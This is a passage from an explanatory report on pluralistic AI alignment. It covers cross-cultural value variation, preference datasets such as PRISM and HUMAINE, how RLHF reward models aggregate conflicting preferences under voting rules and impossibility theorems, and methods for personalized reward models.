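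Even so, most disagreement about values occurs within countries. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, a psychological study, asked people in different countries for concrete examples of abstract values. Their examples usually varied more within a country than between countries, and the study cites earlier research that found the same for how strongly people endorse the values. As with the 60% and 40% groups, country can be the best single clue to a person's values and still leave most of the variation unexplained.

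Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, examined cases where a country's norms conflict with what a person would rather do. In one scenario, a diner in an American restaurant can leave the customary 15–20% tip or round up the bill. The researchers gave 63 such scenarios to 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, and asked what they would do themselves and what would be socially appropriate. These questions concern social norms and everyday preferences more than deep values.

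The country where the scene took place best predicted whether people followed the norm. The participant's own country came second, and age and gender had no significant effect. Someone who never tips at home may well tip in New York, and an assistant given only the user's nationality would fail to predict this.

People also agreed with one another least about scenarios set in their own country. Borah and colleagues suggest that people notice more variety in a culture they know and rely on simpler ideas about unfamiliar ones. This is a risk for group-level systems, because members of a group may disagree about a norm that looks settled to outsiders. The evidence is thin, because the study collected about 65 judgments per scenario, divided between two questions and five countries, so each measure of agreement rests on a handful of people.

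Language models did not reproduce this disagreement well. Borah and colleagues compared how often six models and the participants chose the personal preference over the norm. When the models were given the participants' country, age and gender, two made choices closer to the participants', one moved further away, and the other three changed little. The models were also poor at identifying which scenarios divided people. The highest correlation between a model's uncertainty and the participants' was 0.24.

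A few background facts about a person can be very informative on political questions. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) compared demographics with a person's earlier answers and with a value profile that a language model had written from those answers. They trained Gemma 2 9B to predict the person's remaining answers from each kind of information, and measured how much each reduced the model's error.

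For ratings of hate speech and toxic chatbot conversations, the earlier ratings helped most, the value profiles came next, and demographics added little. For American political opinions, demographics beat the value profiles because they included each person's political affiliation. This exception depends partly on counting political affiliation as a demographic. Unlike age or ethnicity, a party is something people choose largely because of their values, so knowing a person's party comes close to knowing some of those values.

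The profiles kept more than 70% of the useful information in the earlier answers, and combining a profile with demographics generally worked best. But a profile based on toxicity ratings contains phrases such as "high tolerance for offensive language", which describe a reaction more than a value that might explain it. The experiments also tested predictions of the same kind of answers the profiles were based on, so they do not show that a profile drawn from someone's reactions to insults would help with advice about a parent.

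Sorensen and colleagues also used the profiles to group people. They looked for a small set of profiles that together predicted everyone's answers well, then assigned each person to the profile that fitted best. Two such groups predicted toxicity ratings better than the raters' countries did. Four groups predicted hate-speech ratings better than how religious the raters were, and four predicted political opinions better than whether people called themselves liberal or conservative.

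The political groups largely reproduced the divide between liberals and conservatives, although the method had no access to anyone's ideology. The toxicity groups were spread almost evenly across every demographic category. People evidently fell into types on this question, but census categories would not have revealed them. A developer could therefore keep the practical benefits of groups without assuming that they must follow nationality, age or religion. The system would still need some of a user's own answers to place them in a group.

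### Taste in chatbot answers

Studies of chatbots mostly measure which answers people like. The best-known dataset is PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Its 1,500 participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants chose their own topics, though the researchers asked for some conversations about personal values and some about controversial issues. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated each answer from "terrible" to "perfect".

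Kirk and colleagues found that participants' backgrounds somewhat influenced what they talked about. Older participants asked more about elections and travel than younger ones, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. Of the links between identity and topic that the researchers tested, 11% were statistically significant at a level where chance alone would produce about 1%. But people from very different backgrounds often asked the same thing. Seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists, in almost the same words. Participants who asked the same question still differed over which answers they preferred.

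The ranking of the models also changed with the group. One of Meta's Llama models fell seven places among participants in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven places among those in Africa. Some of this may be chance, because rankings also varied a great deal between random samples of 100 participants. A more robust finding is that no model suited most people, even within one country. In the American sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being someone's first choice out of four models. If people chose at random, each model would have a 25% chance.

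HUMAINE, a later project, compared demographic traits using a much larger sample. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) ranked 28 models by having 23,404 people in Britain and the United States talk to two anonymous models at once and choose the better one. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans under 35 but tenth among Britons aged 55 or over.

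Age seems to matter more in HUMAINE than in the studies of values and norms, where country mattered most, but the two results are compatible. HUMAINE covered only two countries, which are culturally similar, and measured how much people liked a conversation as a whole. A younger person may prefer a chattier model without holding different views about family duty. Participants also picked their own topics, so a model could do well with older users because it handles their favourite subjects well. Many of the lower-ranked models were also too close to separate statistically, so a tiny difference in popularity can move one of them several places.

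Two follow-ups to PRISM suggest that developers cannot easily ignore groups and learn each user's taste directly. For *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues invited 530 of PRISM's participants back two years later to try several models, one of which received a description of the user. Some descriptions contained only demographics, while others added a summary of the person's stated preferences and past conversations. The kind of description made very little difference.

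Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed the original PRISM ratings in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* and found that people have stable individual tastes, especially about the length of answers. But personal information improved predictions of their later choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what everyone likes improved them by 1.11. Participants had a median of only six conversations each, too few to estimate anyone's tastes well. A small sample of a person's own choices can therefore reveal little about them, just as their group may.

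## What happens when conflicting preferences are merged into one reward model

A developer who cannot learn each user's preferences separately has to combine the preferences of many people. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model does this by giving each answer a single score, however much the raters disagree. Developers rarely choose how to weigh one rater against another, but their method of fitting the scores implicitly determines it.

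### From choices to scores

The Bradley–Terry model treats every choice as partly random. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then:

probability that a rater picks A = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Only the difference between the scores matters, since adding the same number to both leaves the probability unchanged. Training applies the formula in reverse and adjusts the scores until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. With two answers, the best scores reproduce the observed shares exactly. If a share p of raters picked A:

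a − b = ln(p / (1 − p))

An even split gives a difference of 0, a 60% majority gives 0.41, and a 90% majority gives 2.20.

The formula suits a single rater who struggles to choose between two similar answers. If that rater picks A 60% of the time, the answers are probably about equally good. When the choices come from different people, the same 60% may reflect two groups with firm and opposite preferences, but the formula still gives a score difference of 0.41.

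Suppose a chatbot can give one of two answers to people who ask how to pay for a parent's care. Answer A compares the prices of care homes, and answer B explains an allowance for families who cannot afford a care home. Each answer has a utility, the economists' term for its worth to a person, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Utility to the 60% who can pay | 0.6 | 0.5 |
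| Utility to the 40% who need the allowance | 0 | 1 |
| Average utility | 0.36 | **0.70** |
| Share who choose it | **60%** | 40% |

If everyone picks the answer that gives them more utility, A scores ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than B. Yet B's average utility is almost twice as high, because the first group gains little from A and the second gains a great deal from B. If the base model gives the two answers equally often and β is 10 in the training formula, the trained model gives A 98% of the time.

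Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a similar case. A company trains a chatbot for college applicants on feedback from its customers. Most of them have high incomes and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Most users gain slightly, while students who depend on the grant lose a great deal. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving full weight to strong feelings can also be dangerous, since it lets people with the most extreme preferences decide.

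The result in the table depends on people choosing consistently. Suppose instead that each person follows a Bradley–Terry formula of their own, in which c measures how reliably they pick what they value more:

probability of picking A = 1 / (1 + e^(−c × (utility of A − utility of B)))

With c = 5, the users who can pay pick A only 62% of the time, because the two answers are almost equally useful to them. Those who need the allowance pick B 99% of the time. Overall, A gets 38% of the choices, so B gets the higher score. A would get the higher score only if c were above about 16. Some inconsistency in users' choices therefore helps, because people choose less consistently when they don't care much which answer they get.

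### What one comparison per person can show

Suppose half of one population strongly prefers A and the other half strongly prefers B, while everyone in a second population is indifferent and picks at random. If each person makes one anonymous comparison, A gets 50% in both populations, and adding participants would not help tell them apart.

The two cases call for different responses. A third answer that both halves find acceptable might be much better for the divided population, or the system might ask users which kind of answer they want. Neither step would achieve much for the indifferent population. An aggregation rule that favours equality, like some of the welfare functions discussed earlier, has the same problem. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one answer worth 2 to everyone and another worth 3 to half the population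 and 1 to the rest. An egalitarian rule ranks the first higher, but if each person compares the two answers once, the choices split evenly.

Researchers can tell the two populations apart by asking each person the same question twice. Everybody in the divided population gives the same answer both times, while only half of the indifferent population does. People may remember their first answer, so researchers would have to space the questions out, as the kidney study described earlier did. Its participants departed from their usual answers much less often than people choosing at random would.

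Collecting several comparisons of different answers from the same person also helps, because they show which preferences occur together. Halpern and colleagues' survey describes two results that assume an answer's utility depends on a limited set of known features, such as its length or tone. One comparison per person is not enough to determine which of two answers an egalitarian rule should prefer, but under mild further conditions, two per person are enough to determine the whole distribution of preferences.

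Asking people to choose the best of three answers can also reveal more. If half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every pairwise comparison splits evenly. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. A best-of-three question distinguishes the two populations, because nobody in the first would choose B and nobody in the second would choose A. The survey cites a proof that such questions identify preferences almost completely under suitable assumptions. It also mentions response times, since people tend to take longer over choices they find close.

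None of these methods works without assumptions. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always rank answers by average utility from anonymous comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Their proof applies when people always pick the answer they value more. Hired raters usually compare many pairs each, so their comparisons could often be grouped by rater, but standard training pools the comparisons and ignores who made them.

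### The voting rule inside a reward model

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the rater's identity, the instructions the rater received, and passing errors of judgment. They proved that a reward model fitted to such data ranks answers by their Borda count, a score used in voting. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another answer. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model free to give every answer its own score.

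*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a set of 23 votes.

| Number of raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

In the usual form of the Borda rule, an answer earns two points for each first place and one for each second place. C gets 25 points, B gets 24 and A gets 20, so a reward model would score C highest. Instant-runoff voting picks A, and ranked pairs picks B. The majorities also form a cycle, with 12 raters preferring A to B, 13 preferring B to C, and 15 preferring C to A. No set of scores can match all three majorities, because scores always put the answers in an order.

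The Borda rule is attractive because it rewards answers most people find acceptable and marks down divisive ones. C wins here because only four of the 23 raters put it last. Critics object that the rule favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

Raters can also manipulate the result. The four raters in the first row like C least. If they claimed to prefer B to A, B would rise to 28 points and beat C.

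Near-copies of an answer can change the outcome even when no one is dishonest. Suppose the developer adds a paraphrase of B, and raters split evenly between the two versions. C now wins 35 of its individual comparisons and B wins 35.5, so B moves ahead. Language models produce many paraphrases of their most likely answers, so this is a practical concern. Halpern and colleagues' survey describes a remedy that gives less weight to answers that are close to many others, but somebody has to define when two answers are close.

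The scores do follow average utility in some cases, for example when people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, though some unusual distributions are exceptions. Differences in how much people like a given paraphrase might come close to meeting this condition. The care example does not meet it, because the users who find A useless are the same ones who find B essential.

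Real reward models also fall short of the theorem's ideal because they score all answers with one function and cannot adjust each score separately. The survey cites a proof that if a model computes scores as a weighted sum of fixed features, fitting the other comparisons can make it rank two answers in the wrong order, even when every rater agrees on which is better.

### Majority labels and averaged ratings

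When several people rate the same pair of answers, many developers record only the majority's choice before fitting any scores, so a 60–40 split looks identical to a unanimous vote. According to the survey, this step replaces the Borda rule with the Copeland rule, which scores each answer by how many others it beats by majority. With the 23 raters above, every answer beats exactly one other, so the result is a three-way tie.

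In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested what is lost through such simplification. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to use five-point scales to rate chatbot answers to prompts about gender. About three people rated each answer, and they disagreed in 85% of cases. The researchers then prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways, trained seven language models on each version with direct preference optimization, and used GPT-4o-mini to score the toxicity of the trained models' answers.

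| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | **−0.242** |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Keep one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Use only answers with full agreement | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. But averaging did about as well, even though it merges conflicting judgments into one number. The benefit may therefore come more from recording how toxic people found an answer, which a majority vote discards, than from keeping each person's view.

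Only about 15% of answers had full agreement, so the version trained on them had far less data, which could explain some of the other differences. The study also measured only one quality, which nearly everyone wants less of. It does not show that people with minority views were happier with the resulting models.

### Impossibility theorems

Since the choice of rule matters so much, one might look for a rule that everyone could accept as fair. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, argues from a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951 that this search cannot fully succeed. The theorem concerns rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one ranking. No such rule can meet all of these conditions for every possible set of rankings:

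- If everyone prefers one option to another, the combined ranking puts it higher.
- The order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- The combined ranking contains no cycles.
- No single person's preferences always decide the outcome.

The Borda rule breaks the second condition. When the four raters swapped A and B in their rankings, B overtook C, although nobody had changed how they ranked B against C.

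Mishra also applies Amartya Sen's theorem that no rule can both always follow unanimous preferences and let at least two people each decide a private matter of their own. The conflict arises when people have preferences about one another's private affairs, for example when a religious user objects to strangers receiving secular advice. Mishra concludes that RLHF cannot align a model with everyone through a democratic process, and recommends that companies disclose their voting rules and build models for specific groups of users.

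The recommendation to disclose the rule is sensible, but the theorems give less support to building models for groups. Arrow's theorem applies whenever two people may disagree about three options, even if they share a country or religion. Dividing users into groups therefore helps only as far as the members of each group agree.

Conitzer and colleagues draw a more practical lesson. Social choice theorists, who study how groups make decisions, have spent decades examining what happens when Arrow's conditions are relaxed. Relaxing the second condition allows many workable rules, and theorists have compared their strengths and weaknesses in detail. The theorem is also about rankings, whereas people can express preferences in richer forms such as grades or approvals. A system also doesn't have to choose a single winner. Some voting rules select a small set of options that together represent the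 voters, and a chatbot could present such a set in one answer.

These replies weaken the claim that fair aggregation is impossible, but a developer still has to choose among several defensible rules that can select different answers, as they did for the 23 raters.

### How much average utility can be lost

Arrow's theorem gives no indication of how bad the results of an imperfect rule might be. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this with a ratio called distortion:

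distortion = highest average utility possible / average utility the method achieves

A distortion of 1 is the best possible score. In the care example, always giving answer A has a ratio of 0.70/0.36, or about 1.9. A method's overall distortion is its ratio in the worst possible population. The analysis assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that there is unlimited data about a single prompt, and that everyone chooses by the noisy formula above with the same c.

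Even the best method has some distortion if each person makes only one comparison. Suppose c is 10, and 32% of people give one special answer a utility of 1 and all other answers 0. The remaining 68% give the special answer 0 and each of the others 0.1. The majority picks another answer over the special one 73% of the time, while the minority nearly always picks the special one. Every comparison therefore splits evenly, and no method can identify the special answer. Its average utility is 0.32, compared with only 0.07 for each of the others. If there are many answers, a method will almost certainly choose one of the others, reducing average utility by a factor of about 4.6.

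Gölz and colleagues proved that in the worst case every method loses at least a factor of:

(c / 2) × (1 + e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−c))

They also proved that RLHF loses at most the square of this factor if training doesn't constrain the model to stay close to its base model.

| c | Chance of picking an answer with 0.5 more utility | Least possible distortion | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
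| 5 | 92% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantees get worse as people choose more reliably because, as in the care example, reliable choices reveal the order of a person's preferences but not their strength. The minimum in the table also applies when each person makes several comparisons, provided the method almost never picks an answer that would lose a majority vote against each of the others. RLHF and most respected voting rules meet this condition. A method could do better by using how each person's choices relate to one another.

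In practice, developers use the penalty described at the start of the report to keep the trained model close to its base model. RLHF can then do far worse, with a distortion that grows exponentially with c. This happens when most comparisons involve an answer that the base model rarely gives. The reward model's scores fit those comparisons well at the expense of the rest, and can reverse the order of the answers the base model gives more often. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared answers come from the base model.

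*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the least possible distortion with or without the penalty. It trains a model whose answers no other model's answers would beat in an average comparison, and it needs no scores. For the 23 raters, this model would give B 64% of the time, A 27% and C 9%, although the reward model scores C highest. A person who asked once would get one of these at random. The method also does not help the 40% in the care example if people choose consistently, because with only two answers and 60% in favour of A, it would always give A.

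### Remedies that keep more than one score

Developers can use several reward models when a single score would hide a disagreement. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proves that one reward model cannot represent sufficiently diverse preferences. It proposes learning a separate reward model for each group of raters and training the language model to raise the score of the worst-served group. In the care example, the reward model for families who need the allowance would score B far above A. The other group's model would score A only slightly above B, provided its members sometimes waver. The language model would therefore give answer B to protect the worst-served group.

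This rule lowers average utility somewhat when the protected group is small. If only 1% of users needed the allowance, A would have the higher average (0.59 against 0.51), but the rule would still choose B. The developer must also put the groups' scores on a common scale, because the Bradley–Terry formula determines only the differences between scores within each model. The method also has the same problems as other group-level systems, such as disagreement within groups and a lack of data on small ones.

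Siththaranjan and colleagues avoid dividing people into groups by having the reward model predict a distribution of scores for each answer. Developers can treat a wide distribution as a sign that people may disagree about the answer. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had been told to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, without telling the model which instruction applied. The method detected the hidden conflict, as differences between answers explained 53% of the variation in predicted scores on the mixed data, compared with 89% on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data.

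Developers can also use the distributions to be cautious, by judging each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted distribution. The researchers tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one for 25% of these prompts. The cautious method lowered the figure to 13% in the best version, with only a slight loss of accuracy on helpfulness. Without it, the same version did worse than the ordinary model, at 32%.

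Caution has a drawback when people disagree about values or needs. An answer about a care allowance may be essential to a few families and irrelevant to everyone else, which gives it the wide distribution that a cautious system avoids. The distribution also does not show who likes the answer. It cannot recover information missing from the comparisons either, so a pair of answers that divides people can still look the same as a pair they are indifferent between.

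Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, try to reproduce the split of opinion. They train a small set of reward models and give each a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for any two answers, the total weight of the models that prefer the first equals the share of people who do. In the care example, a model that prefers A could have a weight of 60% and one that prefers B a weight of 40%. The method requires the number of raters who chose each answer, but not their identities or groups.

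Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, but a small set can be a good approximation. Halpern and colleagues proved that an average squared error of ε can be achieved with a number of models at most proportional to 1/ε, however many people there are. They also proved that removing models with extreme views reduces accuracy by only a limited amount. In practice, they train one model at a time, focusing each new one on the splits that the earlier ones predicted badly.

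On four datasets, sets of two to four reward models matched preference splits on new prompts better than any single model that always picks one side could. On a 60–40 split, that single model would have a squared error of at least 0.4², or 0.16. This comparison is lenient, since an ordinary Bradley–Terry model also predicts percentages and can match a 60–40 split exactly. The set's advantage comes in later training, when a developer can use each reward model to train a language model with a different outlook. The developer can then show users several answers, let them choose an outlook, or draw one at random according to the weights.

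The set reproduces how many people hold each preference but not how strongly they hold it. Its models also may not resemble any real person. Two models that rank three answers A, B, C and C, B, A would be perfectly calibrated for a population that ranks them B, A, C and C, A, B. Half the time the system would give A, which is nobody's first choice. Halpern and colleagues accept this limit and note that fixing it would require rankings or choices among larger sets of answers.

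### One score and one model

Most of the losses described so far come from giving everyone the same answer, or the same random mix of answers. A single language model can avoid this by giving different people different answers if it has information about them, and a reward model that receives the same information can score the same answer differently for each person. The next section discusses reward models that work this way, using a variable for each user.

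Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, illustrate the gain with two equally common types of user and two answers. Each type gives one answer a utility of 1 and the other 0, and the two types prefer opposite answers. Any fixed mix of answers has an average utility of 0.5, but one model that knows the user's type can reach 1. In the care example, giving A to those who can pay and B to those who need the allowance raises average utility to 0.76, from 0.70 for the best single answer. Choices alone are enough to find this solution because everyone within each group prefers the same answer, so the strength of their preferences no longer matters.

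Real users belong to several overlapping groups but can receive only one answer. Brodkey and colleagues developed a method that learns a mix of answers for each group and combines the mixes of all the groups a user belongs to. It needs only one comparison per user. With enough data, its worst-case distortion in every group is as low as any method can achieve for a whole population, and is close to 1 in groups whose members share a favourite answer.

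They tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using six overlapping groups defined by traits such as age and expertise. They used the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. Distortion in the worst-served group was 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with Nash learning, which gave everyone the same mix. Serving the coffees at random scored 1.12, so Nash learning left at least one group worse off than random choice did. The size of the gain may not carry over to questions about values, because the researchers chose the groups partly by looking at a sample of the data and because coffee preferences are a matter of taste.

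The gain depends on what information the system has. Brodkey and colleagues proved that information unrelated to people's preferences leaves the worst case unchanged, and weakly related information may not help much. Suppose users live in two equally large regions, 50% of people in one and 30% in the other need the allowance, and the chatbot has only the user's region to go on. Answer B has the higher average utility in both regions, so using the region cannot raise the average above 0.70. To reach 0.76, the chatbot would need information on whether this particular family can afford a care home.

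## Whether one person's values can be learned from little data

People find it harder to state their values than their circumstances, so a system that adapts to one person usually has to infer that person's values from ratings, answers to questions or past conversations. Most people supply few of these. Even in PRISM, a study that asked people to rate AI responses, the median participant made only 19 comparisons.

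Training a separate model for each person would take a lot of data from that person. Current methods learn from many people how preferences tend to differ, then use an individual's data only to estimate where that person fits. Ten choices between two answers can distinguish at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, kinds of people, and fewer if people sometimes choose inconsistently. That may be enough to locate someone on two or three dimensions, but not to set a language model's billions of parameters.

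### Adapting a shared model without retraining it

The simplest method puts a description of the user into the prompt. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025), a language model writes this description. It reads a small set of the user's comparisons between answers, reasons about what could explain them, and produces a persona that a model uses to judge new answers.

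Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, represent each user by a short list of numbers, z, which a shared reward model receives along with the answer. The Bradley–Terry formula then becomes personal:

probability that the user picks A = e^r(A, z) / (e^r(A, z) + e^r(B, z))

Here r(A, z) is the score of answer A for a user described by the numbers z. An encoder network estimates z from several comparisons by one person, and a reward model, trained together with the encoder, uses z to predict that person's other choices. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises estimates of z that stray from a standard starting distribution. When a new user makes a few comparisons, the encoder estimates their z without any retraining. It produces a range of plausible values, which also gives a measure of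 uncertainty.

As with separate reward models for groups, scores for different users can be on very different scales, which disrupts later training. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace each answer's score with the average probability that the user would prefer that answer to other answers. This average lies between 0 and 1 and amounts to a Borda count for one person.

*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) describes each user as a mixture of a few patterns shared across the population. It assumes that each user has an ideal point in a space of possible answers and prefers whichever answer is closer to it. Suppose a scale runs from 0 (family duty above all) to 1 (independence above all), with two shared patterns at 0.1 and 0.9. A user who weights them 25% and 75% has an ideal point of 0.7. This user prefers "choose a care home" at 0.85 to "have your parent stay for half the week" at 0.4,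 because the first is 0.15 away and the second is 0.3 away. Real spaces have many dimensions, and training does not label them.

For a new user, PAL keeps the shared points and estimates only the weights. A user with no history gets the average of earlier users' weights. If that average is 0.5, the system would offer them the half-week arrangement.

Later methods mostly build on these ideas. LoRe and PReF (both 2025) learn a set of basic reward functions and give each user a weight on each one. According to *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), both fit the weights directly to a new user's comparisons. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) also trains the starting weights, so that a single adjustment to a new user's feedback helps as much as possible. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a person's choices to decide how to merge several specialised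 language models into one. *PerSPL* (2026) adds a shared pool of unrated answers to each user's few comparisons, and estimates how the user would have judged those answers.

| Method | What represents the user | Feedback from each new user in tests |
|---|---|---|
| SynthesizeMe | A written persona | About 3 conversations |
| Variational Preference Learning | Numbers inferred by an encoder | 2 to 8 comparisons |
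| PAL | Weights on shared ideal points | 1 to 1,000 simulated answers |
| Cai and colleagues | Weights on two reward functions | About 3 conversations, or 50 comparisons |
| Shen and colleagues | Weights for merging models | 10 or 25 comparisons |

The last column shows how much feedback the researchers supplied, which may not be enough to learn someone's values. Shen and colleagues do estimate the remaining uncertainty. In simulations where users behaved exactly as the method assumes, ranges meant to contain a user's true weight 90% of the time did so 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons.

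### New users with no history

All these methods treat a person with no history roughly as an average user, so the first conversations are no more personalized than they would be with a shared model. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) notes that personal reward models generally rely on a persistent user identity or a log of past interactions. Someone who uses a chatbot without an account would therefore always be treated as roughly average. A developer could start from demographics, but these predict little about an individual.

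A system can learn a user's values from fewer answers if it chooses its questions well. When 90% of people prefer the same one of two answers, a new user's choice conveys 0.47 bits of information on average, compared with 1 bit when people split evenly. Poddar and colleagues had their system pick the comparisons that would most reduce its uncertainty about the user's preferences, and it performed as well with half as many. They tested this on simulated robots, not chatbots, and the method requires users who are willing to answer questions before they get help.

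### Constructed users and real people

Personal reward models have done best with users whom researchers invented. Poddar and colleagues found no large public dataset of realistic, conflicting preferences, so they built users from a dataset of answers scored on several qualities. One user always chose the more helpful answer and the other the more honest one, and the researchers kept only pairs of answers on which the two disagreed. An ordinary reward model predicted 47% of the choices correctly, and their personal model predicted 76%. No single ranking of the answers can fit both users, because they disagree on every pair. The personal model's task is easier, since one clear choice is enough in principle to tell the two users apart. With four such users and a smaller language model, the personal model raised accuracy only from 53% to 61%. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) still uses these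 constructed users as standard tests.

Cai and colleagues tested the methods on real choices made by 1,287 PRISM participants and 40 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. The table shows accuracy for people who were not in the training data.

| Method | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| One shared reward model | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| Variational Preference Learning | 64.0% | 67.7% |
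| PAL | 61.4% | 65.9% |
| LoRe | 63.1% | 68.6% |
| SynthesizeMe, trained version | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| Cai and colleagues | **64.9%** | **69.0%** |

On PRISM, two of the four earlier personal methods did clearly worse than the shared model and the other two did about as well. The new method gained 0.7 percentage points on PRISM and 1.2 on the summaries, where each new user supplied 50 comparisons. It did slightly better with a newer underlying reward model, but most of the other methods did not use that model. These results agree with the reanalysis of PRISM described earlier, in which personal information improved predictions by at most 0.13 points.

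Cai and colleagues also report that, even with their method, accuracy was below chance, at about 38%, for the tenth of PRISM users whose choices were predicted least accurately. They interpret these users as having unusual preferences, but luck could produce the same figure. A typical participant made 19 comparisons, and half of them, about 10, are used for testing. If a model had exactly a 65% chance of predicting each choice correctly for every user, its accuracy for the unluckiest tenth would still average about 37%.

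PAL also gained little in its own test on real people, predicting 59.3% of their choices between summaries with one shared pattern of preferences and 59.7% with five. Chen and colleagues suggest that the raters had followed strict instructions about what makes a good summary, which would have hidden their own preferences. In their simulations, learning several patterns from too few answers per person could reduce accuracy.

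Researchers often use synthetic personas, invented people whom a language model plays, because real data is scarce. *PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,586 of them, built from American census records, personality scores and details such as hobbies and quirks. For each question, GPT-4 wrote an ordinary answer and then rewrote it to suit the persona. The dataset assumes that the persona prefers the rewritten version. When GPT-4 played the persona, it chose that version 96% of the time, but it had also written both answers and helped to write the persona.

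The researchers checked this with 80 participants, each of whom imitated one of 20 personas, and GPT-4 agreed with them substantially. People and GPT-4 evidently draw similar conclusions from the same description, but these could include the same stereotypes, and the check does not show what a real person who fits the description would choose. GPT-4 had also removed about 8.5% of the draft personas as inconsistent, although some real people have combinations of traits that look inconsistent. *Whose Personae?* (2025) reviewed 63 studies that used synthetic personas and found that only 35% explicitly discussed whether the personas represented the intended population.

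### Asking people about their values

Poole and Jahanbakhsh's system, described earlier, uses a 57-item questionnaire from cultural psychology instead of ratings of chatbot answers. Users rate from 1 to 6 how much each person described in the questionnaire resembles them. These ratings measure how important each of 19 values is to the user, and for each request the system selects the two values that best combine importance with relevance.

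Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested several ways of steering Llama 3.1 8B. One names the two selected values in the prompt, along with relevant values that the user ranks low. Another also uses small add-ons, one for each of the 19 values, which the researchers trained on pairs of answers that did and did not express the value. The system activates the add-ons for the two selected values, so the same 19 add-ons can serve every user.

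Spearman's rank correlation measured how closely the order of the most prominent values in an answer matched the user's own order. It is 1 if the orders are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If a user ranks four values as family, independence, security and achievement, and an answer swaps only the first two, the correlation is 0.8. One language model rated how strongly each answer expressed each value, and another scored the answer's reasoning from 1 to 5.

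| Information about the user | Agreement with profile | Quality of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Demographics | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| All 19 values | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Selected values | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Selected values, with added training | **0.522** | 3.41 |

Selecting the relevant values worked better than giving the model everything, partly because the shorter prompt also specified which values to play down. The four versions ranked in the same order with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a commercial model, without training. The gains may be smaller for typical users, because the researchers chose the 152 profiles in the test to be as different from one another as possible. The scenarios were also synthetic, and each put two values in conflict.

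Human readers noticed much less difference. In a separate study, 51 people rated how strongly answers expressed particular values on a six-point scale. Naming the selected values in the prompt raised the average rating for those values from 4.44 to 4.62. Ordinary answers already scored high, but the rise was still only about an eighth of the possible increase. The study did not include the version with added training, so it is unknown whether readers would notice that version's larger gain. It also did not test whether people found advice based on their own values more useful.

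Values such as power and achievement were the hardest for the models to express. The researchers suspect that ordinary training makes models cautious and considerate, so they more easily give advice based on care for others. A user who puts their career first might therefore get a less faithful answer about a parent's care than one who puts family first, even if both completed the same questionnaire. The model that scored reasoning also gave lower marks to answers based on these self-focused values, possibly because it was biased against the values themselves. Human readers rated the version with added training more leniently, giving its reasoning 3.88 on average.

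### The measured gain from knowing the user

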